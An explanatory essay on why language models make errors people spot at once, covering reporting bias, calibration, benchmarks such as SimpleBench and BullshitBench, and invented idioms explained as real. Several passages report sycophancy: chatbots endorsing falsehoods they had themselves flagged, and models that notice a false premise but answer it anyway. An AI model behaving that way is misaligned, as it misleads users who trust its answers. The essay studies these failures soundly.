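# Why language models make mistakes that people notice at once, and why the models do not notice them

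## Fluency, common sense and self-knowledge: what the words mean and where models stand

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. People use these models to draft letters, write software and prove theorems, but the models sometimes make mistakes that almost anyone sees at once. In 2024, leading models answered 9.11 when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is the larger number. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy listed this mistake with several similar ones in *Jagged Intelligence* (2024).

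Anyone who has handled money sees that 9.90 is more than 9.11. The models could state the rule for comparing decimals, so they had the knowledge in some form. Their training text also contained many software version numbers, where 9.11 comes after 9.9, which may explain the wrong answer. For any mistake of this sort, it matters whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to use it, and whether anything in the model marked the answer as doubtful before a person did.

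### How training produces fluency

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they collect an enormous body of text and split it into tokens. A token is a word, part of a word or symbol that the model reads and writes as a single unit. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by lowering the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The value of −log p is 0.69 when p = 0.5 and 4.6 when p = 0.01.

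The program writes by picking a token according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and starting again with the longer text. The pick is usually partly random, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next.

Models become fluent early in this training because nearly every token carries evidence about spelling, grammar and style. Good sense depends on far fewer tokens. A recipe that says to boil an egg for forty minutes can be perfectly grammatical, with its only error in one token among several hundred. Getting that token right barely changes the average. More text and larger models improve the prediction of such tokens too, but a model writes well long before its good sense is reliable. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey that draws largely on models now superseded, reports that researchers trace many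 elementary failures to this training objective, which favours completing a familiar pattern over working a problem through. The survey also reports that models have trouble holding back habitual responses and often continue a learned pattern after the situation has changed.

In the second stage, post-training, developers tune the model to be helpful. They train it on good answers that people have written, and then reward it for answers that raters prefer or that an automatic check confirms. Software can often check answers in mathematics and programming, so developers can run this kind of training on a vast scale. An automatic check for whether everyday advice makes sense is much harder to build. Post-training also gives the text its confident, obliging tone, and some of it rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

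### What writers leave out

Fluent text is grammatical, well organised and plausible, but it may not be true or sensible. A sensible answer has to fit what readers know about the world. This includes physical common sense, the everyday knowledge of objects, places and actions. For example, many models have advised users who want to wash their car to walk to the car wash, even though the car has to be there too. It also includes social conventions, which are shared expectations about what to say or do in a situation that members of a group follow and expect others to follow. A shop assistant who asks "How are you?" is greeting the customer, not asking about their health. Finally, it includes idioms, fixed expressions such as "kick the bucket" whose meaning comes from usage and can't be worked out from the words alone.

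Models can learn idioms well from text, because idioms are made of words and dictionaries explain them. Conventions are harder to learn this way, because people follow them far more often than they describe them. Song and colleagues cite studies in which models gave contradictory moral judgements when the question was slightly reworded. Physical common sense should be the hardest to learn from text, because writers assume that readers already have it.

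Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, named this problem reporting bias, the tendency of text to leave out what everyone takes for granted and record what is unusual. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, phrases such as "my head" and "her head" occurred 18.9 million times, and the same phrases with "spleen" 47,216 times, although almost everyone has one of each. The word "murdered" was about four times as common as "breathed". Part of the explanation is the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People have reason to mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. Gordon and Van Durme add that people hardly ever state some facts because they are born knowing them or learn them by handling things before they can talk. For example, an object cannot be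 in two places at once, and nobody can grab what is out of reach.

Gordon and Van Durme were considering programs that collected facts by counting statements. A language model predicts words, and facts that a sentence only implies also help with that. "Both my legs hurt", one of their examples, presupposes that the speaker has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often do. A reader of "she walked into the house" can infer that houses are larger than people without being told. Reporting bias therefore makes physical common sense harder to learn from text, but not impossible.

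*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a word's meaning a model can learn from text alone. The study used two collections of ratings in which more than 4,000 people judged words on numerical scales, such as how exciting "flower" is, how easily it calls up a picture, and how much one experiences it by smelling or by moving the torso. Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, by now old models from OpenAI and Google, for about 4,442 words.

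One test measured whether a model agreed with an individual person as well as two people agree with each other. On the seven scales with no direct link to the senses or to movement, such as emotional tone, size and concreteness, the four models matched the human level in 16 of 28 comparisons. They did so in 4 of 24 comparisons on the six sensory scales, and in 2 of 20 on the five scales for movements of parts of the body. All six of those sensory and bodily matches came from GPT-4. GPT-4 and Gemini, whose training had included images, both came closer to people on visual features than the text-only models did.

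These results are indirect evidence about grounded knowledge, which is knowledge tied to how things, people and practices behave, and not only to how people write about them. A model that misjudges how strongly people associate "ladder" with their legs may still give sound advice about climbing one. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (Ciaccio and Rinaldi, 2025), a commentary on the experiment, also asks how much sensory experience language already captures. If it captures a lot, reading about a smell differs less from smelling it than the scales suggest. Models can also close some of the gap without a body. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, a 2026 paper from Ghent University, reports that further training on human ratings reorganised a model's representations. The improvement was uneven, and the original model's performance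 on a concept barely predicted the tuned model's performance on it.

### Why people notice at once

Readers check a sentence against what they know while they are still reading it. In an experiment in Nijmegen, 30 people read sentences one word at a time while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brains' electrical activity. One sentence came in three versions, in which Dutch trains were yellow, white or sour. Dutch people know that their trains are yellow, so "white" is false, while "sour" makes no sense as a description of a train. A word that fits badly produces a negative swing in voltage, called the N400, about 400 milliseconds after it appears. Both "white" and "sour" produced a larger N400 than "yellow". The two effects began at about 300 milliseconds and peaked at the same time, and the effect of "sour" was only slightly larger than that of "white".

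The response to "white" did not come later, as it should have if readers first worked out what a sentence meant and only then compared it with the facts. Words also have to fit the situation under discussion, which may differ from the world at large. After a cartoon-like story about an amorous peanut, "the peanut is in love" produced a smaller response than "the peanut is salted". An answer that ignores an obvious feature of the situation fails to fit in this way. The N400 shows only that a word was hard to fit in, and a reader may need longer to say what is wrong.

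People also recognise quickly when they have no answer. The psychologists Sam Glucksberg and Michael McCloskey showed in 1981 that people say "don't know" fastest when they have nothing relevant in memory. Participants took longer to say it when they had earlier learned explicitly that the fact was unknown. Glucksberg and McCloskey proposed that people first search memory quickly and say "don't know" at once if they find nothing on the subject. If they find something, they have to examine it before giving up.

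Next-token prediction does not by default stop a model from answering when it lacks knowledge. The model produces probabilities for the next token even when its training text contained little about the subject. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and developers have to train the model to produce it when appropriate.

### What a model can know about itself

The lack of such a check was central to Karpathy's remarks in 2024. He used "jagged intelligence" to describe how models do some very hard things well but fail at some very easy ones, with no obvious way to predict which. Models of that year could identify thousands of species of dogs or flowers but could not tell whether two circles overlapped. GPT-4o counted two r's in "barrier", which has three. Karpathy observed that people's abilities tend to grow together from birth to adulthood, so an employer who hires a mathematician does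 not test whether she can count. He thought the biggest gap in models was in "cognitive self-knowledge", but he did not consider the problem fundamental. He expected developers to supply this self-knowledge with better post-training methods than imitating human-written answers. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had described a similar "jagged frontier" in 2023, and essays such as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* have since brought the idea to general readers.

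Self-knowledge here means a model's information about what it knows, what it can do and how it works, whether that information appears in what the model says or in how it acts. This covers several abilities, and a model can have one without the others.

A model may have information about whether a particular answer is right. Researchers test this partly through calibration, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model states 70% confidence, it is right 70% of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level. Good calibration alone does not expose mistakes, because confidence must also be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

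Where it is, the model can abstain, by declining to answer or saying "I don't know", when an answer would probably be wrong. How often it should abstain depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses k points and an abstention scores zero. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). The model should therefore answer when p is above 50% if k = 1, but only when p is above 90% if k = 9. Many tests set k at zero, so a wild guess never scores worse than abstaining. Benjamin Van Durme, who co-wrote the paper on reporting bias, later worked on this problem with other researchers. They extracted confidence scores while models reasoned and accepted only answers whose scores were above a threshold. With more computing time, the models gave more right answers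 and were more confident in the right ones.

Knowing which kinds of task one does badly is different from spotting a particular mistake, because it has to come before the attempt. Someone with a poor sense of direction looks at the map before setting out, and need not be able to spot any particular wrong turn. Similarly, a model would use a calculator or warn the user when a question belongs to a type it often gets wrong.

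Self-knowledge also includes information about how the model works inside, for instance that it processes text as tokens rather than letters. Training data includes many descriptions of language models, so a model can explain this correctly but still not use the information when someone asks it to count the letters in a word.

### Where models stand at the end of 2026

The best-known test of everyday sense is SimpleBench, a set of questions about space, time, social situations and misleading wording that should require no more than a high-school education. It has 213 questions with six options each, and testers run every question five times and average the accuracy, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page. The front page of SimpleBench lists scores of 83.7% for a group of nine people and 81.9% for Claude Fable, a model from Anthropic. Newer models have since passed the human score, according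 to *SimpleBench* (2026), the browser company Tabbit's record of the leaderboard on 8 September 2026.

| Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 17.8% | SimpleBench |
| o1-preview (2024) | 41.7% | SimpleBench |
| GPT-5 Pro (2025) | 61.6% | SimpleBench |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (2025) | 76.4% | SimpleBench |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 81.9% | SimpleBench |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 83.6% | Tabbit |
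| *Nine people* | *83.7%* | SimpleBench |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro (2026) | 86.5% | Tabbit |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 86.6% | Tabbit |

Random guessing among six options would score 16.7%, so GPT-4o did hardly better than chance. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, which is below chance and suggests that the wording of the questions drew it towards wrong options, as trick questions are meant to do.

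The human score is imprecise because it comes from only 225 answers, 25 from each of nine people. Chance alone could move an average over that many answers by about five points in either direction, so Claude Fable 5.1's three-point lead is close to a tie. The people, all native English speakers, also missed about one question in six, so we can learn little from a model's failure on a single trick question until someone has tried the same question on people.

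Models now also score highly on puzzles from ARC Prize, an organisation that designs tests to be easy for people and hard for machines. ARC Prize's *Results* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three versions of the test in November 2026. In the third version, the player has to work out the goal of an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this earlier model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

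Meanwhile, the models' most advanced abilities are now beyond what any such test can measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions two results in mathematics. One is formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a reported formalization in Lean of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Lean is a language that lets a computer check mathematics.

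The exam, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, has 544 elementary prompts. In one, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must count the mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on single tries. When Kelly and colleagues counted a family as solved only if the model got every variant right on every run, the average of the five fell to 85.8%. The best of them reached 92.4%, and Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra.

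All five leading models solved every task family when one success in four tries was enough, so they could do these tasks but did not succeed every time. Across all 18 models, the gap between this lenient count and the strict one ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Models fail less often in ordinary use than on the exam, because an original question was included only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 answered it incorrectly on at least one of four tries. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* also reports significant progress over the six months before the release. Visual tasks produced 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less on them than on text tasks. Only 16 of the 544 prompts test common sense and physical reasoning, too few to measure well how reliably a model handles the unstated facts of everyday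 life.

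## Invented idioms and nonsense questions explained as if they were real

Most questions contain an assumption. "When did she stop smoking?" assumes that she once smoked, and "What does this proverb mean?" assumes that the proverb exists. If the assumption is wrong, the question has a false premise, and a useful reply has to correct it. Language models have often answered such questions as if the premise were true.

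### GPT-3 and the eyes of the sun

OpenAI opened its model GPT-3 to outside testers in 2020. GPT-3 had only been pre-trained, so it just continued the text it received. To get it to answer questions, the programmer Kevin Lacker gave it a short list of questions with factual answers and added his own question at the end. He described the results in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020).

GPT-3 did well on ordinary facts, so Lacker tested its limits with questions that no normal person would ever discuss. GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes and a spider has eight, but it also answered that the sun and a blade of grass each have one. It answered that a quoit contains three bonks, and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 was not quite able to call a question nonsense or answer "I don't know".

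GPT-3's responses to nonsense questions depended heavily on the prompt, the text a user gives a model. A follow-up, *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, took up Lacker's questions with a prompt that described an AI which answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 then rejected nonsense questions of the kind it had answered for Lacker, although its parameters had not changed. After a list of questions with straight answers, another straight answer is the most likely continuation, whatever the question. The new prompt made a rejection likely too. GPT-3 therefore had some information that separated nonsense from sense, but Lacker's prompt did not lead it to use that information.

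Two years later the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender asked GPT-3 similar questions. It gave 18 hours and 33 minutes as the world record for walking across the English Channel, and October 2016 as the date of the Golden Gate Bridge's second journey across Egypt. It also predicted that a violin would break into four parts if someone dropped a jelly bean on it. In his Economist essay *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (2022), Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

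He thought GPT-3 had no concepts, only an enormous amount of absorbed text. On subjects no text covered, such as dropping a grain of salt on the Andromeda galaxy, it babbled at random with no sense that it was doing so. Most users never found this out because they asked questions whose answers were publicly available.

*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, a reply by rictic on the forum LessWrong, again used a prompt to get different answers. The prompt told GPT-3 to reply "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer any question about something that actually happened. The programmer Simon Willison recorded the wording in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*. According to rictic, GPT-3 could often tell nonsense questions from real ones with this prompt.

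The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that the prompt led GPT-3 to separate ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. If so, GPT-3 would also reply "yo be real" to questions that were unusual but meaningful. The prompt does not clearly cover a question such as whether a grand piano would fit in a lift, which is neither nonsense nor about something that happened. Davis's suspicion applies to any test made up entirely of nonsense questions, because a model that rejected every unusual question would get full marks.

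A commenter on the LessWrong reply noted that the models behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot apparently got Hofstadter's questions right, although they still made things up on other subjects. Hofstadter had allowed that networks combining language with sight, hearing and physical action might eventually recognise absurd questions, but chatbots that worked mainly with text recognised his within a year or so.

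### The badger in Google's search results

In April 2025, people found that they could type a made-up phrase into Google Search, add the word "meaning", and often get an explanation of it. The explanations came from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's Gemini models write for the top of a results page. Greg Jenner posted the most famous example on the social network Bluesky. He had searched for "You can't lick a badger twice" and received the explanation that you can't trick someone a second time after tricking them once.

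Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* gives more examples. AI Overviews explained "You can't open a peanut butter jar with two left feet" as meaning that some things take skill or dexterity, and "Rope won't pull a dead fish" as meaning that force achieves nothing without cooperation. For "You can't golf without a fish", the overview suggested that the fish might be the golf ball, because of its shape.

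The same invented idiom could get different explanations. PC Gamer's *AI Overview is still 'yes, and'-ing completely made up idioms* describes two searches for one invented saying about computer hardware. The first overview explained it as a warning against pairing a weak processor with a powerful graphics card, and the second as advice not to repair a graphics card by baking it in an oven. Unlike a real idiom, an invented one has no established meaning that a dictionary can confirm, so its meaning depends on what the model constructs each time.

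Google replied that when people make nonsensical or "false premise" searches, its systems look for the most relevant results in the limited web content available, and that an overview sometimes appears in an effort to give helpful context. It called searches with little relevant web content "data voids" and had rolled out changes to keep overviews from appearing on them. Google's *AI Overviews* (2024), a post about earlier mistakes, gave the example "How many rocks should I eat?", which practically nobody had searched for and few web pages had seriously considered.

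Android Authority's *Here's what's going on with Google's funny explanations of made-up expressions* (2025) partly defended the overviews. It argued that searches for unknown phrases are often sincere, because new expressions appear all the time and people mishear or misremember old ones. It also judged that the overviews' part-by-part interpretations were rather good explanations of what a speaker could have meant. Its main complaint was that users could not tell whether an explanation came from a source or was Google's best guess.

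This defence covers only half of the claim in the overviews. "Someone who said this would probably mean that you can't fool a person twice" is a reasonable guess. "The idiom means that you can't fool a person twice" adds a false claim about how English speakers talk. A reader learning English could then use the saying and confuse people.

Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw?* (2025) describes a Google results page with an overview that confidently explained an invented phrase, alongside a notice that the search had found no results for the exact words. The overview did not reflect the search engine's finding that the phrase was missing from its index.

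### From a saying's form to its meaning

The badger explanation shows how a model can explain a saying that was not in its training data. When the word "meaning" follows a short, folksy sentence in that data, the next text is usually an entry in a dictionary of idioms or a page for language learners, and those pages explain sayings that people really use. The model therefore assigns a high probability to a continuation such as "This idiom means".

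The sentence pattern then narrows down what the explanation can say. "You can't ... twice", which also occurs in "You can't step into the same river twice", suggests that something works only once. "Lick" has an old colloquial sense of beating an opponent, and badgers have a reputation for fighting back. An explanation about an opponent who will not fall for the same thing again fits all of these. Each token is probable given the ones before it, and the model does not need any record of people using the saying.

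In Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts*, a reporter searched for the meaning of "milk the thunder". Google's AI Overview cited an article on odd English phrases that explained "steal someone's thunder" and "crying over spilt milk", so the article contained both important words but not the phrase itself.

People can interpret a new saying in much the same way as models do, and they have to, because every proverb is new to them once. They usually also notice that they have not heard it before. Recognizing that a saying does not exist is a different kind of task from interpreting it, because people don't write down which sayings do not exist. A model has to infer this from the saying's absence from its training data, and the inference depends on how likely the saying would have been to appear there if people used it.

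Suppose that a fraction r of the sayings people ask about are real, and that a reader would already have met a real one with probability d. If the reader has not met a particular saying, the probability that it is real anyway is

r(1 − d) / [r(1 − d) + (1 − r)].

Let r, the probability that a saying someone asks about is real, be 0.95, since most people who ask about a saying have heard it somewhere. If a reader knows 99% of the sayings in a language, an unfamiliar one has only a 16% chance of being real. If the reader knows half of them, the chance is 90%, so the reader would be right to assume the saying exists. Someone who grew up with the language can therefore treat unfamiliarity as strong evidence that a saying is invented, but a learner can't.

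A model that has read most of the English web should be in the first position. To benefit from this, it needs an internal signal that the saying is unfamiliar, and that signal has to affect its answer. Researchers have studied such signals mostly with people's names, which a later section covers. The formula also predicts that models will find it harder to reject invented sayings in languages for which they have less text.

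People also overlook false premises when the wrong detail resembles the right one. The psychologists Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson reported in 1981 that most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's. Fewer people make this mistake when the name has less in common with Noah. This helps to explain why saying that the sun has one eye seems such a strange mistake. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures, whereas nothing about the sun resembles an animal with eyes.

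### Real and invented sayings in Persian

*FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) measures how models handle invented sayings in Persian. The name stands for hallucination in fixed figurative expressions, which are idioms and proverbs. The researchers tested six models from 2025, since replaced by newer ones, on 600 items divided equally among three tasks.

In the first task, the model has to supply a Persian idiom or proverb that matches a definition. Two native speakers sorted the answers into real sayings with the right meaning, real sayings with the wrong meaning, and expressions that do not exist. For the definition describing a person who thinks himself superior to others, the right answer is an idiom about a thread spun separately from the rest. One model produced "a mouse in a haystack", which is not a Persian saying. In the third task, the model has to give a Persian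 equivalent of an English idiom, and the native speakers sorted the answers in the same way.

| Model | From a definition: correct | From a definition: invented | From English: correct | From English: invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.5% | 20.5% | 65.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 15.0% | 60.0% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5% | 27.0% | 32.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 22.5% | 39.5% | 15.0% | 76.0% |
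| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.5% | 42.0% | 30.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.0% | 69.5% | 4.5% | 94.0% |

The definition figures are for definitions written by people. When Hosseini and colleagues had GPT-4o reword the definitions, most models' results changed by only a few points. In the translation task, word-for-word translations of the English count as "invented" because the instructions asked for an established Persian saying.

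The second task is closest to the badger. It consists of 200 fakes, and the model has to say whether each one is authentic. Hosseini and colleagues made them in four ways:

- They changed one important word in a real saying. Persian speakers say that the moon won't stay behind the clouds, and the fake has the sun.
- They turned a saying's meaning round. "A wise enemy is better than a foolish friend" became "A foolish friend is better than a wise enemy".
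- They had GPT-4o write new sayings with the structure and rhyme of Persian proverbs.
- They had GPT-4o write new sayings around familiar figures, objects and customs from Persian culture.

Native speakers checked that none of the fake sayings appeared in dictionaries or in ordinary use. Models generally did better on the sayings with one changed word and on those that used cultural references. They did worse on reversed sayings, in which all the words are familiar, and on those that only copied a proverb's structure.

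Every model judged each fake saying twice, once when asked whether it was real and once when asked whether it was fake. The wording made a large difference, but it is unclear which version caused more mistakes, because the paper's main text and appendix label the two prompts in opposite ways. The table therefore calls them A and B. According to the main text, A asks whether the saying is fake.

| Model | Accepted as real, wording A | Accepted as real, wording B | Accepted under both |
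|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 94.5% | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5% | 45.0% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.0% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.0% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |

The last column follows from the other two and from the share of fakes on which a model reached the same verdict both times, which Hosseini and colleagues also report. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 63% of the fakes under one wording, but only 2.5% under both. It contradicted itself on 61.5% of them, giving the same one-word answer to opposite questions. Most of its mistakes therefore came from a preference for one answer, and are little evidence of whether it took the sayings for real. Gemma3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, accepted many of the fakes under both wordings.

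Davis's suspicion about GPT-3 also applies here, because the task contains no real sayings and a model that rejected everything would score perfectly. Qwen3 accepted few fakes under wording B, but it could produce the right saying for only 7% of the definitions. It may have rejected the fakes because it could distinguish them from real sayings, or because it had learned hardly any Persian sayings. Asking the same questions about real sayings would show which explanation is right.

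Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by contrast, was among the best at supplying real sayings and invented the fewest when given definitions, but it accepted far more fake sayings than GPT-4.1. A model can evidently know many real sayings and still fail to notice a fake one.

Hosseini and colleagues say that only native speakers with a strong cultural background could identify the subtler fakes, but they do not report how ordinary Persian speakers score. Learners of Persian would probably do badly, and would be the most likely to believe an invented saying that a model had explained to them.

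Models also tended to find puns where there were none. In *Pun Unintended* (2025), Alessandro Zangari and colleagues altered puns to remove the double meaning. "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" depends on two senses of "joke". If the sentence ends with "my life became chaotic" instead, the pun is gone, but models still tended to find one. The altered sentence keeps the familiar opening of a joke, just as an invented proverb keeps the form of a proverb. In both cases, the form suggested a meaning that checking the words would have ruled out.

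### Technical nonsense

Invented sayings test whether a model can distinguish the sayings people use from made-up ones. BullshitBench tests whether a model can detect that a question in professional language makes no sense. Peter Gostev of Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, created the benchmark. Its second version has 100 questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics, which use 13 techniques for making nonsense out of real terminology.

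One nonsense question in *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (Gostev, 2026) asks how much of the variation in how often a team releases software is due to the indentation style of its code, and how much to the average length of its variable names, after controlling for the project's age and file sizes. The terms are real and the statistical phrasing is correct, but nobody has any reason to think that indentation affects how often a team releases software. A Claude Sonnet model replied that there is no meaningful way to measure this. A Gemini model began with a similar objection, but then called both measures strong indicators of a team's engineering culture and continued its answer on that basis.

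Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade every answer. They mark an answer green if it clearly rejects the question, amber if it raises some doubts but still goes along with the premise, and red if it treats the question as valid. Arena reports results for 88 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The share of green answers ranged from 2% to 91%.

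| Model | Clear rejections |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent beta) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| o3 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% |

These models date from early 2026 or before, so the table does not cover the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models that lead other tests at the end of the year.

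More time to reason did not reliably improve the models' results here, although it does on most hard problems. In several families, the models did worse with reasoning turned on. Gostev read many of GPT-5.4's reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its answer. Quite often, a single line questioning the premise was followed by some twenty paragraphs of trying to solve the problem. Sometimes the doubts reappeared at the end, but the model still offered a solution. Gostev guesses that developers had rewarded the models heavily for solving tasks and had given them little practice in leaving a task unsolved.

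If he is right, the models in these cases detect the problem but fail to act on it when they answer. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology found something similar with a different method, according to WXXI News' *RIT researchers find that AI chatbots have a truth problem* (2026). They had five chatbots produce true and false statements and then check which were which. The researchers then pretended to believe some of the falsehoods when talking to the chatbots, which often went along with statements they had themselves marked as false. Gemini and DeepSeek did so more than the others, and Claude was more resistant. Ashique KhudaBukhsh, who led the work, thinks the models may have been trying to please the user.

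### What the BullshitBench scores measure

The blogger Ashita Orbis analysed 8,000 of the benchmark's published answers and argues in *BullshitBench v2* that the scores combine two things, whether a model notices the nonsense and whether it then declines to engage with it. The judges' instructions give no credit to an answer that treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then works with it. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash was asked about the "fiduciary intensity" of each paragraph in a board resolution. It replied that this was not a standard legal term, then proposed a definition and built a scoring system on it. All three judges gave the answer zero, the same score as an answer that accepts the term as real.

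Such cases are a minority. Ashita Orbis searched the 3,242 failing answers for phrases such as "nonsensical" and "not a real concept", and found them in 194, or 6%, compared with 33% of the passing answers. The search misses doubts expressed in other words, so the true share may be higher. But giving partial credit to these 194 answers would barely change the ranking. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 2, the average for Anthropic's models would rise from 1.352 to 1.364, and the average for OpenAI's from 0.769 to 0.782.

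According to the analysis, answer length may also help explain the disappointing effect of reasoning. In 25 comparisons of the same model with more and less reasoning, scores rose with more reasoning in 8, fell in 11 and did not change significantly in 6. With more reasoning, Claude models wrote slightly shorter answers and other models wrote longer ones. The judges have to decide whether the answer outweighs the objection, so a long answer is at a disadvantage even when it contains the same objection as a short one.

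In one extreme case, Gemini 3 Pro without reasoning began its reply by flatly rejecting a nonsensical legal question, and got full marks. With reasoning, it called the question magnificent, wrote an essay that drew on psychology and signalling theory, and got zero. Ashita Orbis sees a deeper understanding in the second answer. But a lawyer who had asked the question in earnest would have come away believing that the question made sense.

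However, the change in length explains only about 14% of the variation in the change in score (a correlation of −0.38). Gostev's explanation could account for much of the rest.

The judges disagreed on 30% of the answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was 0.664, just under the 0.667 that researchers conventionally require for even tentative conclusions. The GPT judge scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the other two judges did. Since the final score is an average of three, this added less than 0.09 points to OpenAI's results, which is small next to Anthropic's lead of 0.58. The Claude judge did not favour Claude models, although Ashita Orbis had suspected that it would. *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, the shorter account, discloses that Orbis did the analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

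That account also contains the best argument for scoring only what the user sees. If a model recognises that a medical concept is fictitious but supplies a treatment plan for it anyway, the patient is no safer. Arena's charts use the term "detection rate", but the scores are a poor measure of how often models notice that a question makes no sense. They are a sound measure of how often models clearly tell the user so.

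### Whether training can remove the failure

Claude models improved the most on BullshitBench. Claude Opus 4.1 clearly rejected 43% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 79%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 91%. OpenAI's models improved from 12% for GPT-4o to 48% for GPT-5.4. Google's rose from 15% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 48% for Gemini 3 Pro, then fell to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Arena concludes that developers can train models to detect nonsense, and that larger models or more reasoning do not automatically produce this ability. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 has 685 billion parameters and rejected 13% of the questions, while Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion and rejected 78%. Arena does report that larger models tend to do better among those whose size is public, but Gostev saw no clear pattern when he plotted the open models separately, and he considered the sample too small to be conclusive.

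The first part is plausible but less certain, because nobody outside Anthropic knows which change in training produced the jump. Anthropic has published research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users rather than tell the truth, and its guidelines for Claude call for honesty even when the truth is unwelcome. Training of this kind would probably raise the scores. The early prompts for GPT-3 also support this explanation. If a sentence of instructions could get a model to reject nonsense it would otherwise have answered, the model already had at least part of the ability, and training only had to make it use that ability by default.

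Training on another model's answers does not seem to be enough to teach a model to challenge nonsense questions. According to Anthropic, the developers of Kimi, MiniMax and DeepSeek trained models on large numbers of exchanges with Claude, more than 13 million in MiniMax's case. Ashita Orbis found that these models averaged 0.646 on BullshitBench, against 0.656 for models with no known link to Claude. This may be because few of those exchanges involved questions with a false premise, which would have left the models few examples to learn from.

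A model can also learn to reject too much. All 100 questions in BullshitBench are nonsense, so it can't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejects odd but legitimate ones. A doctor who asks about an unusual combination of drugs, or a programmer with a strange but real bug, needs an answer. Developers would have to measure both kinds of error to know whether training had improved a model's judgement or only made it reject more questions.

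Models that get better at spotting nonsensical technical questions may not improve as much at spotting invented sayings. A model can infer from facts about indentation and release schedules that one doesn't affect the other, but facts about badgers don't establish whether English has a proverb about licking them. Training can make a model more likely to question whether a saying exists, but the model must also reliably recognize which sayings it has seen before.

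Letting a model look a saying up helps less than one might expect. Hosseini and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could replace the native speakers who graded the Persian answers, and let both models search the web to check whether an expression existed. GPT-4.1 agreed with the native speakers on 58% to 76% of the answers, depending on the task and on which model had written them, and Gemini on 65% to 79%. GPT-4.1 often classed nonexistent expressions as real ones given the wrong meaning, especially when they resembled plausible idioms.

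## Walking to the car wash: a physical requirement left unstated

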